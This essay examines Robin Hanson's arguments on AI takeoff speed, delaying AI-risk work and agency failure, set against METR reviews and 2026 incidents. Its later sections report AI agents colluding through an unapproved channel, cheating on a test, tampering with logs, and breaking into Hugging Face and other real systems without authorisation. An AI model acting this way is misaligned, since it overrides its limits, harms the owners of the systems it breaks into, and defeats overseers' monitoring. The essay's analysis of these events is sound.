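Progress could come in small steps and still give one developer a decisive lead, if that developer took the steps faster and kept them to itself. Hanson had separate reasons to expect the gains to spread. Farming and industry, which he used as comparisons in 2008, transformed the world without leaving one inventor in charge. In 2016 he told Open Philanthropy that an innovation usually helps in one industry, so its owner can't outcompete every firm in the economy. Google's software, for example, gave it a large advantage in its own business, but a small one compared with the whole world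 economy. Rivals can also copy the innovation or trade with its owner.

During the Industrial Revolution, Europeans were better at producing innovations than other societies, but they still needed to trade, so their methods spread. Hanson's main exception was early humans, who gained a decisive advantage over other species, which could neither copy them nor trade with them. He thought an AI would have to be similarly independent of everyone else to take over.

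In a later interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson compared AI with corporations. He said that a corporation is more capable than any individual and can improve itself, but none has outgrown the rest of the world. Investors already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so he would want to know why one project had found something so much better than the others.

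The leading laboratories have remained close enough to overtake one another. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* examined their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, which put it in the lead. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and it then took the lead. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by only about three months on average.

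A three-month lag matters more as progress speeds up. At ten times the pace, it equals two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Copying may also become harder. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors more clearly where it stands, and companies usually keep such information secret.

The gains have not spread nearly as widely as Hanson imagined. Few organisations can afford the computing power for large training runs. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, companies owned about 80% of the computing power, up from 40% in 2019, and the United States hosted about three quarters of it. So far, Hanson has been right that no single project would leave the others behind. But he imagined a large population of specialised AIs trading skills, whereas today a few companies compete with general-purpose models.

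### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky's foom argument depends on AI improving AI, and this has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

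The cause of the acceleration remains uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was just benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

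Even if AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, one doubling of the pace is not foom. A doubling replaces *m* with 2*m* in *y = mt*, Yudkowsky's equation for an unchanging researcher, and produces a steeper straight line. The index scores that nostalgebraist examined roughly follow a straight line before the change and a steeper one after it. But the index's units are somewhat arbitrary, so a straight line could still represent exponential growth in what AI can do.

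Evidence for foom would have to show each gain in AI's research ability bringing the next one sooner, even after allowing for extra staff and computing power. It would also have to show one developer pulling steadily further ahead of rivals that also use AI for research. Outsiders might notice this late, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's published loss figures already include an unreleased model that is well ahead of its best public one.

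## Whether work on AI risk could wait

### The case for waiting

Hanson thought people should usually wait for a problem to appear in some substantial form before trying to solve it. He told AI Impacts that AI would deserve a good deal of effort at some point because it would be a large part of the world. But in 2019 nobody knew how human-level AI would work, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it. People who work on the problem later will know these things.

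In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson argued that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to about $130 in a century, but only to $2.65 in twenty years. This argument is much weaker if AI is close, and it fails if the research takes decades however much anyone spends on it.

Hanson also thought that useful safety work needs a concrete design. The designers of a nuclear plant ask what would happen if each part failed, then each pair of parts, and change the plan accordingly. Hanson had no objection to anticipating failures this way, even though most of them never happen. But the exercise needs a plan that specifies the parts, such as pipes and struts, and an abstract description of a future AI doesn't specify any.

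Finally, he expected most problems with AI to show up on a small scale first, as problems with cars do. A single crash kills few people, and crashes happen often enough for people to learn from them. He accepted some exceptions, such as weapons that rival countries should agree not to build. But he doubted that AI would bring many problems that people must solve before seeing any sign of them.

Bergal raised the case for field-building, which means recruiting and training researchers before the problem arrives. Hanson asked her to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said they might have worked out that a treaty is sometimes better than an arms race, but could have done little with the idea. He thought a field was worth building only shortly before people needed it, and that starting ten or a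 thousand times too early would be crazy.

The example shows that people can prepare far too early, but whether 2019 resembled the year 1000 depends on how far away AI was. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and the United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945, so anyone who began preparing for nuclear war in 1939 had less than seven years. Hanson still used a version of the comparison in 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as writing that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. By 2023, millions of people were using large language models, and researchers had concrete systems to study.

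### How much attention AI risk deserved

Hanson wanted some people working on AI risk at all times, because nobody can judge when more work is needed without knowing the subject. He said that 10 people might be enough to think about future problems in the abstract, and that 100 probably would be. Part of his case for the higher number was that work on AI risk had taken decision theory, the study of rational choice, in new directions. He thought this had academic value whether or not it made AI safer.

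Hanson was more concerned about the much larger number of people who think about the future in their spare time. He thought far too many of them focused on AI risk, which they could do little about. He favored dividing attention among scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra for those with extreme consequences. He suggested a book with one chapter on AI risk and 19 on other scenarios.

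In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, Byrnes asked what the other 19 chapters would be about. He could see only two broad possibilities, that technological development stops forever or that advanced AI becomes central to everything people do. Even if ems came first, he expected them to invent other kinds of AI. A reader suggested that Hanson had in mind *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of about 20 chapters on large dangers, only one of which is about AI. Still, Hanson's rule justifies one chapter in 20 only if AI risk accounts for about 5% of the total after adjusting for consequences, and he never estimated the other 95%.

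Hanson also feared that early alarms about AI would discredit later, justified ones. Space enthusiasts had been saying for fifty years that the time for colonisation had come, and people had learned to ignore them. A hundred careful experts might keep their credibility, as he thought computer security experts had, but they could not control the message if 100,000 fans were shouting alongside them.

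Byrnes replied that in nearly everything he read on AI safety, the writer was careful to say that nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive. But at least one prominent warning gave a timeframe. Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, quoted Elon Musk as saying that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most. Ten years passed without anything most people would describe that way. AI developers still listen to outside critics, however. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for an assessment of its models.

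### Whether the stakes are unusual

Long raised the argument that AI might be the only known danger that could destroy everything of value. Hanson called this hyperbole, since anything that kills everyone would do the same. He also did not think human descendants could be trusted to keep today's values. He said each generation has lost control of the next, whose values have changed. Unless something limits these changes, he said, they should be seen as a random walk, which can eventually end up arbitrarily far from where it began.

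If values drift like a simple random walk, their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of generations, so a hundred generations move them about ten times as far as one. If AI packed those hundred generations of drift into one lifetime, people now alive would experience a change that their ancestors never faced. Hanson acknowledged in 2022 that AI might speed up drift in this way, and answered that people who fear this should try to slow change in general, since big changes can happen without AI. But it may be easier to influence the values of a machine that people are still designing than those of a whole culture, which would be a reason to start with AI.

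In the months before the interview, Hanson had also argued with Christiano about how AI might go wrong without foom. Christiano worried that machine learning is better at pursuing goals people can easily measure than goals they actually care about. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Humans would gradually lose influence over society, perhaps without a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

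In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson treated this as an agency problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone you hire to do what you want. Agents can earn extra income, called agency rents, because the person paying them cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that the payer's losses grow in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose an AI produces $100 of value and its owner loses 20% to agency problems, keeping $80. If a better AI produces $200 and the loss stays at 20%, the owner keeps $160. The owner is worse off with the better AI only if the loss rises above 60%.

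Hanson knew of no research showing that smarter agents cause such large losses. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and the rents in their models are still modest. He compared humanity to a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and suspected the child would do better with cleverer ones.

Christiano replied that these models also assume a perfectly rational employer. He expected an agent who can work out things the employer can't to cause the same trouble as an agent with private information, which Hanson agreed can make agency harder. He also thought the child would be worse off once a neighbouring ruler got much smarter advisers, because competition would force the child to defer more and more to their own advisers. Hanson answered that only some kinds of private information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and asked for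 a concrete model of the effect.

Christiano also said that Hanson had misread him. He feared that humans would lose influence over the future, which he thought wasn't very different from AIs accumulating most of the world's capital. Hanson told AI Impacts that this baffled him, since he had taken agency failure to be the whole point. He added that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he didn't see why this one would require earlier effort.

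Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*. They found that the models rarely include agents more intelligent than their employers, and that small changes in a model's assumptions can alter its results. They still thought agency rents could help predict how much wealth AI agents might gain. So Hanson was right that the research does not support Christiano's fear, but it covers this kind of case too little to count against that fear.

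Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a bad outcome. Hanson had written in 2009 that if robots respected property rights, humans could retire comfortably without being central to the world. Someone content with that outcome has much less to fear from Christiano's scenario than someone who wants human values to shape the future.

### When safety takes longer than AI

Byrnes also argued for urgency without assuming foom. He reasoned that if advanced AI takes *N* years to build and learning to make it safe takes *N* + 5, the world will spend five years with AI it cannot control, even if progress is perfectly gradual. In the scenario he imagined, accidents grow worse each year, every proposed fix either fails or makes the AI less useful, and researchers may see exactly what is going wrong without knowing how to stop it.

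This fits Hanson's own rule that people should build a field when the time left roughly matches the time needed. If AI is 100 years away and safety research takes 30, the research can wait 70 years. If AI is 20 years away and the research takes 25, it should have started five years ago. Hanson and Byrnes therefore disagreed about both the time left and the time needed, and Hanson said much more about the time left.

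According to Shah's summary of the other AI Impacts conversations, those researchers also expected the problem to become easier once they knew more about powerful systems. Byrnes agreed that there would be even more to do later, but he listed questions that he did not expect further progress in AI to settle, such as what goals an AI should have, if any. He also thought research directions were easiest to change early on. If someone shows that a line of research leads to a dangerous kind of AI while it is still decades from success, researchers can choose another, but once working code is public, it is far too late to get everyone to agree not to run it.

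### Early research and the first warnings

Hanson said in 2019 that he had sampled the research on AI risk, though not reviewed it carefully, and had seen nothing that seemed worth doing then rather than later. One counterexample was a method for training AI from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had published in 2017. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the system was trained to do what that model rated highly. The experiments used simulated robots and video games.

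In 2022 OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped turn language models into usable assistants. Its inventors did not need to know that the important systems would be language models, which counts against Hanson's claim that useful work must wait for a concrete design. But they had tested it on working neural networks, and it proved useful within about five years. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the more abstract research that Hanson mostly had in mind. The method also rewards answers that people like, which may not be true or safe.

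The incidents of July 2026 are the best test so far of Hanson's claim that problems would come with warning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into one of them. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately in a cybersecurity test, communicated through an unapproved channel. Agents cheated on the test, tried to tamper with logs and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

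Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August because its first search had missed some records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

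These are much like the warnings Hanson expected. They came from concrete systems, did limited damage and led the companies to change their practices. But he had also written in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) that owners who heavily tested and monitored their AIs were unlikely to miss radical changes in them. The January case was not a radical change, but it went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that was testing for dangerous abilities. The tests also gave the models the opportunity to do harm.

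Noticing a problem is also easier than fixing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies poor operational security and two faults in the models as causes: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so it knew about them but had not yet fixed them. This is closer to Byrnes's account than to Hanson's. Hanson wrote in March 2023 that a transition of about a decade would give standard testing plenty of time to notice such problems, a passage that readers discuss in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*. One reader objected that he had derived the decade from only three earlier economic transitions. Even if he was right about the decade, it has to be long enough to fix the problems as well as notice them.

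METR's reviews suggest that the repairs are behind schedule. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. Limited abilities will stop being a reason for reassurance as the abilities grow. The reviewers also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review relied on Anthropic's internal report alone.

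Hanson could reply that years of early work had produced little, as he predicted, and Byrnes that the problem takes a long time to solve, so waiting would have left developers even less prepared. The reviews aren't enough to settle that argument, but concrete systems had arrived by 2026, so there was no longer a case for saving resources until they did.

### Signals for when to act

Hanson suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system to show when to start building the field. It could include experts' judgements of how close AI was to solving particular problems. Developers now set similar thresholds for their own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold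 is less useful as an alarm if a developer and an outside evaluator with extensive access can't be sure whether a model has crossed it.

Hanson had studied one of the signals himself, automation at work. The US database O*NET divides jobs into about 800 occupations, and over twenty years people had rated how automated each was from one to five. Hanson said that 25 fairly mundane features of jobs predicted half the variation in these ratings, and that the pattern hardly changed over the period. Greater automation of a job had almost no effect on its wages or the number of people doing it. A break in the pattern might show that AI had begun to transform work, although most of the automation in the data had nothing to do with AI.

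In 2014 Hanson had offered bets on two broader measures, in response to predictions that software would soon take over many more jobs:

| Measure | Level when he made the offer | What would have to happen by 2025 for Hanson to lose | Odds he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware as a share of the US economy | 1.56% in 2012 | Rise above 5% | 20 to 1 |
| Labour's share of US income | 58%, down from 64% a decade earlier | Fall below 40% | 12 to 1 |

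Chris Hallquist took the second bet, staking $100 against Hanson's $1,200, and another reader accepted the hardware bet for $50. On 1 January 2025 Hanson wrote that he had won the bet with Hallquist but could not find him.

Hanson was right to doubt that AI would transform the US economy within a decade, but he tested that view with bets that were easy for him to win. He would have lost one only if labour's share fell 18 points, three times as far as in the previous decade, and the other only if hardware's share more than tripled. AI could therefore improve enormously without him losing either bet. He acknowledged that bets on demand for software and on worldwide figures would have been better, but he couldn't find the data.

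In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why such measures lag. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and firms to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Labour's share and the O*NET ratings mostly reflect changes at the end of this process.

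Economic measures would give good warning of mass unemployment but little warning of a dangerous system inside a laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and the break-in did not depend on AI first replacing workers. Hanson told AI Impacts that his automation data tracked AI's actual effects rather than extreme possibilities, and that it would mainly show when to prepare for disruption to jobs, investment and government.

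Narayanan and Kapoor, like Hanson, prefer to deal with AI much as people have dealt with earlier technologies. They think slow adoption gives institutions time to adjust, and they oppose drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence. But *What will be left for us to work on?*, a later talk defending their view, makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Companies could reach that point with their internal models while the rest of the economy had barely begun to adopt the previous ones.
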